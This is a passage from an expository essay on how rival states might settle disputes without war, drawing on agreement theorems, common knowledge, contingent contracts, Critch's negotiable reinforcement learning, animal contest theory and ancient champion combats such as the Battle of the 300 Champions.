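Some conversations take nearly 1/ε² messages. In a case Aaronson constructed, each side has a list of secret facts, most of which matter only in combination with facts on the other side's list. A's first estimate reveals its first fact, which changes what B's first fact implies. B's new estimate then reveals that fact, and so on down the lists. The estimates stay about 2ε apart for almost the whole conversation. The two sides could do much better by sending one message each, listing about the first dozen facts with increasingly many random errors towards the end. They would then probably agree to within ε, because the disagreement fades gradually instead of moving down the list. The best lower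 bound Aaronson could prove for every method is only of order log(1/ε) bits, so rivals may have much faster ways to agree than announcing estimates.

### Calibrated predictors and different priors

General staffs are not perfect Bayesians. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace the assumption of perfect Bayesian reasoning with a form of calibration, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. In their model, two predictors, such as a doctor and a diagnostic program, discuss a new case every day and then learn the outcome, and neither needs a prior. If one says 70% after the other has said 40%, the event should happen on 70% of such days. Over enough days, they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. Their final predictions are also more accurate than their first ones.

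Collina and colleagues show how to make any prediction model approximately calibrated in this way, but the method needs a long record of outcomes, and two rivals seldom fight often enough to provide one. Friedman's survey also showed that many officials are far from calibrated. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues have to assume again that the participants are Bayesians with a common prior, who satisfy the calibration condition automatically. Under that assumption, they recover Aaronson's limit up to a constant factor.

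If the predictors name only the action they recommend, the limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, where ε is now how much worse each thinks the other's recommendation could be. With ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, that is 50 rounds instead of 250. But both predictors have to judge actions by the same goal, so this result suits two advisers to one government better than two governments close to war.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior because people and AI systems can't be expected to start with the same one. For two agents and one question, the number of messages needed is at most of order D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible situations. The agents first exchange messages until their information is so detailed that some common prior would fit both sets of beliefs. They then continue as in Aaronson's method. If thirty yes-or-no facts could affect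 a war, D is about a billion, while the other term is 2,500 when ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.1.

Even this limit is too optimistic for some rivals. Nayebi's proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, one of them will soon learn something new from a message. The rivals with the untried guns have no secrets left to reveal, so they could repeat their estimates forever without learning anything.

Nayebi also shows that with N agents and M separate questions, some problems need at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, even when everyone has the same prior. A dispute between two alliances could therefore take much more talk than a dispute between two kings.

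### Agreement without accuracy

Rivals can agree on the odds even when their combined information would give different odds. Suppose A has secretly chosen to land its army in the north or the south, and B has secretly placed its guns in one of the two. A wins if it lands where there are no guns. If each side was equally likely to choose either place, both put A's chance of winning at 1/2, and announcing this reveals nothing about their choices. They agree at once and accept a fair coin toss, although anyone who knew both choices could tell who would win.

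This does not harm the settlement, because each side gets the chance it expected and avoids the war. If they had pooled their secrets instead, the side certain to lose would have given up the prize, and each had an even chance of being that side.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found in 1982 that such cases are rare. For almost all priors, a single step of their process brings both people to the estimate they would have reached by sharing all their information. Suppose both sides know that B puts its guns in the north 60% of the time. A then says 0.4 if it plans to land in the north and 0.6 if it plans to land in the south, so B can infer the plan from A's estimate. But this depends on exact numbers. If B chose the north 50.1% of the time and A rounded to the nearest percentage point, A would say 50% either way. A would also have good reason not to share its estimate, since B could move its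 guns in response.

The loss can be large when two agents have to act on what they agree on. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct cases where agents share a goal and can earn a reward of at most 1. The agents agree immediately on the best action but earn no more than 2^(−*C*/2), where *C* is the number of bits the best conversation would take. If *C* is 10, they earn at most 1/32.

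The agents could keep talking until nothing would change their choice again, which Bedaywi and colleagues call lasting agreement. But this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of things each agent might have observed, whereas an agent with a thousand possible observations could report its own in ten bits. Earlier work that they cite found that agreement does bring accuracy when each side's evidence is less useful once the other's is known. Each of the secrets about the landing is instead worthless without the other.

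In some wars, rivals cannot settle on intermediate odds. In *Agreeing to Agree*, Lehrer and Samet (2003) give a condition under which it can be common knowledge that two people's odds coincide. There must be a finite set of situations throughout which it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event is true. Suppose the stronger army always wins, and each side knows its own strength as a number. In any finite set of situations, a side with the highest strength in the set knows that its rival can't be stronger, so the condition fails. Honest rivals who talked for long enough would then find out who would win. If luck also affects the result, as in the two-type example, even complete knowledge of both armies can leave odds such as 0.8.

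Rivals may also agree on odds that are wrong. Aaronson's limits concern only how soon two people agree, and the prior they share may not fit the world. If both armies learned from the same manual, and it overstates how well attacks work, they will agree on odds that favour the attacker too much, though the lottery would still prevent the war.

### Reports that rivals cannot trust

All these conversations work only if the speakers are honest. Aumann notes that when two people tell each other their posteriors, the posteriors become common knowledge only if the two trust each other. A weak side has the same reason to overstate its chance to its rival as it had to lie to the clerk. Talk can therefore bring rivals' probabilities together quickly only if something else keeps them honest, such as inspections or a penalty for lying. The results apply more directly to people with no reason to deceive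 each other, such as the staffs of two allies who must estimate their joint chances.

Even honest rivals may not achieve common knowledge. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who want to attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. When the messenger gets through, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that he does. If the messenger returns with a reply, the first general knows that the plan arrived, but the second doesn't know that his reply arrived. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, so no number of deliveries produces common knowledge.

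Slow messengers are less of a problem than unreliable ones. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) defines common knowledge between one person at the moment of sending a message and another at the moment of receiving it. If the message is certain to arrive early enough, this kind of common knowledge is enough for the generals to attack together, even if neither knows exactly when it will arrive.

Adding more levels of beliefs about beliefs does not force agreement either. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 2/3 and B puts A's chance at 1/3. With a common prior, these estimates can't be common knowledge. But *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) develops an example by the economist Barton Lipman in which a common prior produces the same estimates, and the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any finite depth, so two governments could confirm each other's letters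 a thousand times and still disagree by 1/3.

### Almost common knowledge

Having every level of knowledge with slightly less than certainty helps more. Roughly, an estimate is common *p*-belief if both sides give at least probability *p* to its being the true estimate, at least *p* to both doing so, and so on without end. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) describes a theorem by Monderer and Samet, later refined by Neeman, that if people with a common prior have posteriors that are common *p*-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − *p*.

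In situation 1 of the earlier example, B assigns probability 2/3 to being in situation 1 or 2, the situations in which A knows B's estimate. The estimates of 1/2 and 1/3 are therefore common 2/3-belief. Under the theorem they can differ by at most 1/3, and they differ by 1/6.

If the two sides would lose 0.2 in total by fighting, common 0.8-belief is enough to ensure that some odds suit both, but if they would lose only 0.04, they need common 0.96-belief.

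Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the shortfall differently. They start from a set of situations that each side can almost recognise, with errors that amount to at most a fraction δ of the set's probability. The fact in question has to hold in all but a fraction ε of the set. (These symbols do not mean what they mean in Aaronson's theorem.) If the two posteriors are common knowledge in this weaker sense, they differ by at most

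(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ),

as long as 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1. With δ and ε both at 0.07, the limit is about 0.196, just small enough for total war costs of 0.2.

The new theorem also covers estimates that can take any value, and rivals who know only a range for each other's estimates. If the ranges are fully common knowledge, they must overlap. Two governments that publish honest ranges 0.1 wide can therefore differ by at most 0.2 about A's chance, which is again close enough when the war's damage to both sides would total 0.2. They would give away less about their plans because they would not have to reveal their exact estimates.

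### War between rivals who know each other's strength

Rational states can go to war because they lack common knowledge, even if both know the true odds. Chadefaux studies this problem in *What the Enemy Knows*. In an appendix, Chadefaux extends the model to two periods with infinitely many types of state B. The extended model has no peaceful equilibrium that is perfect, meaning that neither side relies on threats it would not carry out.

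Such a war can start with a simple bluff. Suppose B is strong and both sides know it. A is weak and has a 20% chance of winning, whereas a strong A would have a 50% chance. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. B used to think there was an 80% chance that A was strong, but a spy has now told B that A is weak. A doesn't know about the spy and thinks there is only a 25% chance that B has found out.

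A could ask for odds of 0.3, which B would accept even if it knew A was weak, or bluff by asking for 0.5, as a strong A would. If B had no spy, it would put A's chance of winning at 0.44 and agree to 0.5. If B knows A is weak, it will fight, which leaves A with 0.1. The bluff is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4 to A, more than the 0.3 it could get without bluffing. So A bluffs, and B attacks because it knows A is weak.

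Both sides knew that A's chance was 0.2, and both would have preferred any odds between 0.1 and 0.3 to the war. They fought because A did not know what B knew. B could have prevented the war by showing A the spy's report, but might then have lost the spy.

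## Letting a future event decide when beliefs differ

Rivals who have told each other everything and still disagree about who would win, like the two with the untried guns, cannot agree on the odds by talking more, but they may not need to. If they judge the chances of some future event differently, they can let that event decide who gets the prize. Each side then values the arrangement by its own estimate of the event's chances.

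No lottery suited the earlier rivals with win estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 and war costs of 0.1 each, because A needed at least a 0.6 chance of the prize and B at least 0.5. Now suppose a third country's army will soon fight a battle with newly bought guns. A gives that army a 0.9 chance of winning, and B gives it 0.4. If A takes the prize when the army wins and B takes it otherwise, A puts its chance of the prize at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.6, so both expect more than they would get from war.

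In a lottery with known odds, the two sides' chances add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.5. If eA and eB are the probabilities that A and B give the event, the total is eA + (1 − eB), or 1 + (eA − eB). It must be at least as large as what the two sides need between them, (pA − cA) + (pB − cB), so a contingent award can suit both only if

pA + pB − 1 ≤ cA + cB + (eA − eB).

Disagreement about the event therefore offsets an optimism gap just as war costs do. In the example, the gap is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 0.7. Even if war cost nothing, both sides could do better than fighting by agreeing that if the army wins, A gets the prize with probability 0.9 instead of for certain. A would then expect 0.81 and B 0.64, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 from a costless war.

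This condition is necessary but not always sufficient. With war costs back at 0.1, a disagreement of 0.15 is enough if A gives the event a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.45, because A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.55. The same disagreement is not quite enough if they give it 0.95 and 0.8. B would expect only 0.2 from the simple award, so the sides would have to add a lottery for the case where the event happens. A would need to win that lottery with probability 0.6/0.95, or about 0.632, which leaves B with 1 − 0.632 × 0.8, or about 0.495, slightly less than B needs.

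The exact test for an event that A thinks likelier than B does uses the lowest chances the two sides will accept, mA = pA − cA and mB = pB − cB. Some award based on the event suits both sides when

mA × eB/eA + mB ≤ 1 and mA + mB × (1 − eA)/(1 − eB) ≤ 1.

The first inequality comes from awards that add a lottery if the event happens, and the second from awards that add one if it doesn't. If eA equals eB, both reduce to the old requirement that the optimism gap be no larger than the combined costs.

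### A policy that favours the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a general result about arrangements of this kind. Two parties with different beliefs and goals build a machine to act for both of them. They know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds. They want a Pareto optimal policy, one that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Critch showed that at each step such a machine must choose the action that maximises

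wA × PrA(*o*) × UA + wB × PrB(*o*) × UB.

Here wA and wB are starting weights, *o* is everything the machine has observed so far, and PrA(*o*) is the probability of those observations under A's beliefs, given the machine's actions. UA is the utility A would expect from the action after seeing *o*. Weight therefore shifts towards the goals of whichever party predicted better. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never shift and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's earlier theorem.

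In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

An indivisible prize is worth 1 to whoever gets it, so the formula reduces to comparing wA × PrA(*o*) with wB × PrB(*o*). The side with the larger product gets the prize, and a lottery is needed only to break a tie. Suppose the third country will fight two battles, and A gives its army a 0.8 chance of winning each while B gives it 0.4. Both treat the battles as independent, and the starting weights are equal. After a victory, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1 in A's favour. If a defeat follows,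 it multiplies A's weight by 0.2 and B's by 0.6, which puts B ahead 3 to 2.

| Battles | A's probability | B's probability | Who gets the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two victories | 0.64 | 0.16 | A |
| Victory, then defeat | 0.16 | 0.24 | B |
| Defeat, then victory | 0.16 | 0.24 | B |
| Two defeats | 0.04 | 0.36 | B |

A expects to get the prize with probability 0.64 and B with probability 0.84, which is enough for both, since A needs 0.6 and B needs 0.5. A fair coin would give each only 0.5. Whenever rivals disagree about how likely an event is and can wait for it, they can both improve on any lottery that gives each side some chance, by their own beliefs, if they make the award depend on the event.

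The theorem does not determine the starting weights. If they were 2 to 1 in A's favour, A would get the prize if it won either battle. A would then expect 0.96 and B only 0.36, so B would rather fight. Critch accepts that a Pareto optimal policy may be worse for one party than walking away. He also leaves open how to get the parties to report their beliefs honestly, and what to do if one has information the other would give something up to learn.

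Critch and Russell (2017) argue in *Servant of Many Masters* that when parties with different beliefs look for the best contract or treaty, they will tend to write bets into it, perhaps without noticing, and that making the bets explicit might attract both parties. They add that the parties must still be willing to uphold the deal after one of them has lost the bet.

### Redescribing beliefs as caring

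A commenter on the online forum LessWrong suggested a way to give rivals the same prior. Someone who thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads makes the same choices as someone who thinks it is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. A and B could therefore both put the chance that the army wins its single battle at 0.5. A would value the prize at 1.8 if the army wins and 0.2 if it loses, and B would value it at 0.8 and 1.2. The contingent award is then worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 to A and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to B, as before. The award now looks like an ordinary trade, in which each side gets the prize in the case where that side values it more.

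*Utility vs Probability*, a post about controlling AI systems, gives the algebra. When an agent compares two actions, it multiplies the difference in their utilities if an event happens by the probability that it happens, and the difference if it doesn't happen by the probability that it doesn't. Doubling the odds of the event therefore changes the choice in the same way as doubling the utilities in the case where it happens. The shared prior must give some probability to everything that either side thinks possible. If A is certain that something won't happen, the new description treats A as indifferent to what happens in that case, so B can have the prize there.

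The method fails if a side can influence the event. Suppose A will keep the prize whether or not the army wins. The original A has no reason to help the army. The redescribed A values the prize at 1.8 if the army wins and 0.2 if it loses, so it does have a reason to help. Adding a constant to A's utility in one of the two cases can remove this motive, but choosing the right constant requires knowing A's actual probabilities.

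Adopting a shared prior also doesn't help rivals set the odds of a lottery. The commenter hoped that AIs with identical priors would agree on how a war would go, and could then skip it and divide the gains accordingly. But suppose A gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning, B gives itself 0.6, and both adopt 0.5 as the chance that A would win. To keep its preferences the same, A now values the prize at 1.4 in the cases where it would win the war, so war is still worth 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A. A fair coin flip is still worth 0.5, so A still refuses it. The shared 0.5 is only a way of writing down the rivals' preferences. Their forecasts still differ, so they would still need an event to bet on.

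### Contingent contracts

Business negotiators make similar bets. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* describes a builder who promises to finish an extension in two months and a customer who doubts it. The customer can offer a 5% bonus for finishing on time and charge a 5% penalty for finishing late. If the builder puts the chance of finishing on time at 0.9 and the customer at 0.4, the builder expects to gain 4% of the fee and the customer expects to save 1%. Lawrence Susskind, an MIT professor whom the article cites, argues that such terms let people live with different predictions and avoid later disputes by settling in advance what happens in each case.

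People often overlook the option of letting a future event decide. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are most likely to find it if they treat their differences as a problem to solve together, and less likely if their concern for the relationship is out of balance with their accountability. Hostile governments that answer to angry publics may be especially likely to miss it.

A willingness to bet can also be a warning that one side knows something the other doesn't. A customer may overpay a builder who knows more about the schedule. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that offered an artist royalties instead of a fixed fee. The offer suggested that the company expected few sales, when it needed to persuade her that the work was worth her time. The company and the artist agreed on a fixed fee.

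B should have the same worry about A's offer to bet on the battle. B will accept the award if it puts the army's chance of winning at 0.5 or less. If B thinks there is a probability *x* that A has secret proof that the army will win, and otherwise keeps its estimate of 0.4, its overall estimate is *x* + 0.4(1 − *x*). B should therefore refuse if *x* is above one sixth. The no-trade theorem implies that rivals with a common prior have no reason to make such a bet for its own sake, so only the saving in war costs could justify it.

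But if the rivals have seen all the same evidence and differ only in their priors, B learns nothing new from A's offer. An offer can also expose a bluff, because if B is only pretending to doubt the new guns to get better terms, it will be reluctant to stake the prize on their failure. The Harvard article makes the same point about builders, who should welcome the bonus and penalty if they meant what they said about the schedule.

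The parties may also influence the event. The builder's bonus is meant to encourage this, but royalties might have given the company a reason to market the artist's work less. A could send the third country ammunition, and B could send some to that country's enemy. One remedy is to bet on a fact that nobody can change. Critch and Russell imagine Alice and Bob betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The rivals could stake the prize on a question like this, since it need not concern the war, but one of them may already know the answer. The outcome of a future event is harder to know but usually easier to influence. The rivals could also choose a contest between themselves, where they are supposed to influence the result.

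### Gains that cannot both be real

A expects to get the prize with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, and they can't both be right. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. Both prefer the duel, but only because their beliefs contradict each other. The economist Philippe Mongin named this spurious unanimity. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that the men's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, but they don't argue that society should stop it.

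Spurious unanimity, in which people agree for conflicting reasons, can also arise when they choose a procedure. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all favour requiring a two-thirds majority, because each group believes that more than two thirds of the voters are on its side. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of spurious unanimity between two politicians who consider the same set of beliefs.

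Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a deal as an improvement only if both parties prefer it and would also both prefer it under some single shared belief. Suppose Ann bets Bill a dollar that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. She puts the chance at 2/3 and he puts it at 1/3. The bet doesn't count as an improvement, because no single probability would make both of them want it.

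The contingent award passes this test when the alternative is war. If both rivals held B's beliefs, they would put both A's chance of winning the war and the army's chance of winning its battle at 0.4. The award would then be worth 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, while war would be worth 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B. Each rival would do better with the award because it avoids the costs of war.

B still takes a risk. If A's beliefs are right, the award gives B only a 0.1 chance of the prize, whereas war would have been worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rivals can limit this risk by choosing an event that neutral observers consider about as likely as A winning a war.

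The award fails the test when the alternative is a lottery that both sides would accept. Under any shared belief, the two sides' chances of getting the prize add up to 1 with either the award or the lottery, so one side can gain from switching to the award only if the other loses. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer a lottery if the rivals can agree on one. If they can't, they are left with war, which is also a bet between sides with contradictory beliefs, and they would lose a fifth of the prize by fighting.

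## Trials of strength in animals, human combat and simulation

A trial of strength is a contest that is less destructive than a war and depends on the same abilities. If the rivals agree that its winner will take the prize, they don't have to agree on anyone's chance of winning, because each can judge the trial by its own estimate of that chance.

In the two-type example, suppose a trial costs each side 0.02 and has the same odds as a war. A strong side expects 0.65 − 0.02 = 0.63 from the trial, compared with 0.55 from war. A weak side expects 0.33 instead of 0.25. Each side would still prefer the trial if it learned the other's type. For example, two strong sides would each get 0.48 from the trial and 0.40 from war.

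More generally, if the trial costs A an amount kA, A prefers it to war when pA − kA is more than pA − cA. The win estimate cancels out, so the size of the optimism gap makes no difference. The prize depends on an event about which the rivals disagree exactly as much as they do about the war. A trial can therefore suit even the rivals with the untried guns, for whom no lottery worked. If a small battle with the new guns has the war's odds and costs each side 0.02, A expects 0.74 from it and B expects 0.54, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 from war.

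A trial also gives strong sides a better chance than weak ones, which a lottery based on unproved claims cannot do if it always avoids war. A weak side can easily tell a clerk that it is strong, but it will win only 20% of its trials against a strong rival. In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, the biologists Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry make a similar distinction between signals that animals cannot fake and signals that they could fake only by losing more than they gained.

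### How closely a trial must follow the war

Few trials would have exactly the same odds as the war. Suppose a trial has the war's odds with probability *r* and is otherwise a coin toss. A strong side then expects 0.5 + 0.15*r* − 0.02, which is at least 0.55 if *r* is about 0.47 or more. So a trial can be good enough even if it imitates the war rather poorly. But if the prize is so valuable that war costs each side only 0.02, and the trial costs 0.004, *r* must be at least 0.89.

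These figures assume that strong rivals would accept the trial too. If a strong side expects strong rivals to refuse and attack, its own choice matters only against a weak rival. War against a weak rival is worth 0.7, so with the original costs the strong side accepts only if *r* is at least 0.73. Between 0.47 and 0.73, strong sides may accept or refuse the trial depending on what they expect of each other.

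A trial can also be too accurate. Suppose the stronger side always wins the trial, but the weaker side would have a 20% chance of winning a war by luck. A weak side then expects 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 from the trial, slightly less than it expects from fighting.

| Procedure | Value to a strong side | Value to a weak side |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trial with *r* = 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
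| Trial with the war's odds | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Trial that the stronger side always wins | 0.73 | 0.23 |

The rivals could correct a trial that is too accurate by adding a lottery. If the winner got only an 80% chance of the prize, a weak side would have the same 20% chance against a strong rival as in a war.

### How animals settle contests

Animals often compete for mates, food or territory without fighting to the end. The biologist Geoff Parker developed a theory of this in 1974. Parker (2019) recalls in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* that its four main variables are the fighting ability of each of the two rivals, which he called resource holding potential, and the value of the resource to each.

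Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that no rare alternative can outperform once the whole population follows them. Suppose the larger of two animals would win a fight with probability *x*, the resource is worth *V*, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by *D*. The smaller animal's expected payoff is (1 − *x*)*V* − *xD* from fighting and zero from leaving, so it should leave if *D*/*V* is above (1 − *x*)/*x*. If the larger animal wins 80% of fights, the smaller one should leave whenever the harm from an injury would exceed a quarter of the resource's value.

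The opposite convention, in which the larger animal leaves, can also be stable if *D*/*V* is above *x*/(1 − *x*), which is 4 in this example. Maynard Smith and Parker think this convention is unlikely in nature. Both animals must be certain which is larger, and a mistake could lead to a fight.

Often neither animal knows at first which is stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore also study a contest with several rounds, like a butting match between two rams. The prize is worth 10, and the loser of rounds one to five loses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. The stronger animal's chance of winning is the same in every round. Both know how unequal they are, but not which of them is stronger. Each decides whether to continue based only on the previous round.

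| Stronger animal's chance of winning a round | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or 1 | Leave after losing the first round |
| 0.85 or 0.9 | Leave after losing the second round |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Leave after losing the third round |
| 0.5 | 28% leave after losing the first round, 72% after losing the fourth |

A loser leaves early and suffers little when a round is good evidence of strength. But when the animals are evenly matched, the result of one round doesn't help predict the next, and an animal that loses four in a row suffers damage of 15, which is more than the prize is worth.

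Animals may also bluff, for example with a mane that makes them look larger. In Maynard Smith and Parker's models, bluffing spreads if others can't detect it without a fight. If animals can learn to tell a bluff from real strength, most populations should eventually rely on real strength. But bluffing can persist where injuries are serious, because an animal that detects a bluff may still have to risk a fight to benefit.

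### Fighting as a series of measurements

In 1983 Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar proposed the sequential assessment model, which treats a contest as a way for two animals to measure their relative strength. It works as follows:

1. The animals begin with little idea which of them is stronger.
2. In each round, both pay a cost and get a rough reading of the difference in strength.
3. Each combines its readings. Chance errors tend to cancel out, so the combined estimate becomes more accurate.
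4. An animal gives up when it is sure enough that it is weaker. Otherwise the contest continues, often with more costly behaviour that gives better readings.

A calculation shows why evenly matched animals should fight for longer. Suppose each round has a winner, and an animal gives up when it is about 94% sure that it is the weaker one. If the stronger animal wins 80% of rounds, a lead of two rounds is enough, and the contest lasts about three rounds on average. If it wins only 60%, the lead must reach seven rounds, which takes about 31 rounds on average.

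The University of Maryland's *Sequential assessment*, a short teaching summary, lists the same prediction and adds that contests should last longer when the resource is more valuable. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) reached similar conclusions about contests in which animals must give something up to gain information. Natural selection favours short contests when the animals give up a lot relative to the value of the prize, each round reveals a lot, and one animal is much stronger.

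This would be bad for two strong, evenly matched sides, who most need an alternative to war. But animals have no treaty to hold the loser to the result, so their contest must go on until one of them wants to leave. Rivals who have agreed to obey the result can stop after a fixed number of rounds, even if neither is convinced that it is the weaker.

### Red deer

Red deer stags compete for females during the autumn rut, but they have good reason to avoid unnecessary fights. *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) reports that on the Scottish island of Rhum, up to 6% of rutting stags suffer permanent injuries each year, and about 25% show some damage, including broken antlers. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If fights kill 4% of bull moose a year, more than 30% will die this way over ten years of rutting.

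Before fighting, two stags usually hold a roaring contest and may then walk side by side in a "parallel walk". In 1979, Clutton-Brock and Albon found that a stag's roaring and walking change as his condition worsens during the rut, so they are a better guide to his current strength than his antlers, which stay the same size. A challenger can test a rival's roaring only by roaring back, so the test takes effort from both stags.

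Clutton-Brock reviews several attempts to predict a stag's success from his antlers. Among 13 stags aged seven to ten, the number of antler points correlated only weakly with fighting ability (about 0.47). None of the antler measures he reviews explained more than half the variation in dominance. When one researcher removed the antlers from every stag in a group, the stags' ranking did not change. Counting an army's weapons may be similarly misleading, as Carroll and Kenkel found with the usual measure of national power.

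Clutton-Brock, Albon and Gibson (1979), in *The logical stag*, found that stags fight most often and most fiercely when they have most to gain, and tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues played stags recorded roars altered to make the caller sound larger or smaller. The stags paid more attention to the larger-sounding callers and replied with more roars.

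In fallow deer, the parallel walk may be a way to stop fighting without losing rank, rather than a way to compare strength. *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer, Dama dama* (2003) found that the walk often came after a bout of fighting and that the eventual loser was more likely to start it. Contests with a parallel walk also tended to end without a clear winner.

### Whether animals judge their rivals

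A contest can sort the strong from the weak even if neither animal learns anything about the other. Each may continue until it is too tired or hurt to go on, and the weaker one will usually reach its limit first. Biologists call this self-assessment. Under mutual assessment, each animal compares itself with its rival, as in Enquist and Leimar's model.

For years biologists thought mutual assessment was nearly universal, because contests were shorter when the rivals differed more in size. *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the biologists Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood, explains why this evidence was weak. Elwood and Phil Taylor simulated animals that knew only their own strength and found the same pattern. When two animals differ greatly in size, the loser is usually very small and tires quickly whatever its rival is like.

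A better test measures the effects of the loser's size and the winner's size separately. Larger losers should last longer under either theory, but if losers also judge their rivals, they should give up sooner against larger winners. In 1990 Elwood and his colleagues found that among small crustaceans called amphipods, large losers fought longer for females, but the winner's size made no difference. Stalk-eyed flies seem to compare the width of their eye stalks, but a later reanalysis of data found that they also relied only on their own size.

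A loser may give up sooner against a larger rival without having judged that rival, because the larger animal may do more damage and bring the loser to its limit faster. Arnott and Elwood suggest testing this with pairs matched for size. Two large animals should fight longer than two small ones if each endures damage up to its own limit, but not if each compares itself with its rival.

Some species combine the methods. Mangrove killifish compare sizes during their displays but seem to learn nothing more about each other once they fight. When one hermit crab tries to take another's shell, the defender responds to how the attacker fights, while the attacker learns little about the defender. Pigs can judge each other but need earlier contests to do it well.

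Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *All by myself?*, combined the results of many studies and found more support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, expected animals to judge their rivals most carefully when fights were dangerous, but found the opposite when they compared 36 species. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, stronger losers generally lasted longer, while the winner's strength had no consistent effect. Of the other 14 species, five seemed to judge their rivals, five seemed to judge only themselves, and four fitted neither pattern.

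Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons may evolve where losing is disastrous. An animal that will probably never mate if it loses has little reason to leave, however strong its rival is. Enquist and Leimar's *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) found that the danger animals accept depends on the value of the prize relative to that of their future. A claimant who would lose everything along with a throne may also have little reason to back down. The comparison across species is only indirect evidence, since Massote and colleagues had to use the presence of weapons as a measure of cost.

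The animal evidence therefore supports using trials of strength mainly to choose a winner. It gives less reason to expect that a demanding trial will lead rivals to the same estimate of who would win a war, though they don't need to agree on that if they have agreed to obey the result.

### Champions in place of armies

Human rivals have sometimes let a few fighters represent a whole army. Ancient literature describes many such combats, though the stories are poor evidence of what armies did. In the Book of Samuel, Goliath promises that the Philistines will serve the Israelites if an Israelite kills him. David kills him, but the Philistines run away instead.

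A better-attested case is the Battle of the 300 Champions, which Sparta and Argos fought in about 546 BC over a border district called Thyrea. Herodotus says that each city chose 300 men and sent the rest of its army home, so that nobody could help the losing side. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were still alive. The Argives ran home to announce their victory. The Spartan, Othryades, stayed on the field, stripped the Argive dead of their armour and carried it to his own camp.

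The next day both cities claimed to have won. The Argives said that more of their men had survived, and the Spartans said that the Argives had fled while their own man had held the field. The armies fought over it, and the Spartans won after heavy losses on both sides. The trial failed to replace the battle because the cities had not agreed on what counted as winning.

Herodotus wrote about a century later, and retellings may have embellished the story of the three survivors. But Thucydides provides some support for the battle itself. He reports that in 420 BC the Argives asked for a treaty that would let either city challenge the other to fight for the district again, as they had once before when both claimed victory. The Spartans thought the idea foolish at first, then agreed because they wanted friendly relations with Argos.

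Equal numbers of champions also remove the advantage of a larger army, so a city with few but good soldiers should welcome such a contest, and a city that relies on numbers should refuse it.

The number of champions also affects how much luck matters. Suppose each of a strong side's soldiers has a 55% chance of beating a weak side's soldier in a duel, and the side that wins most duels gets the prize. With one duel, the strong side's chance of winning the prize is 0.55, which is too low for it to accept in the two-type example. With 13 duels its chance is about 0.64, just high enough for it to accept. With 71 it is about 0.80, the same as in a war. With 301 it is about 0.96, and a weak side would expect no more from the trial than from war. Several different numbers would work, but the rivals can choose a suitable one only if they have some idea of how the duels relate to the war.

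### Trial by battle

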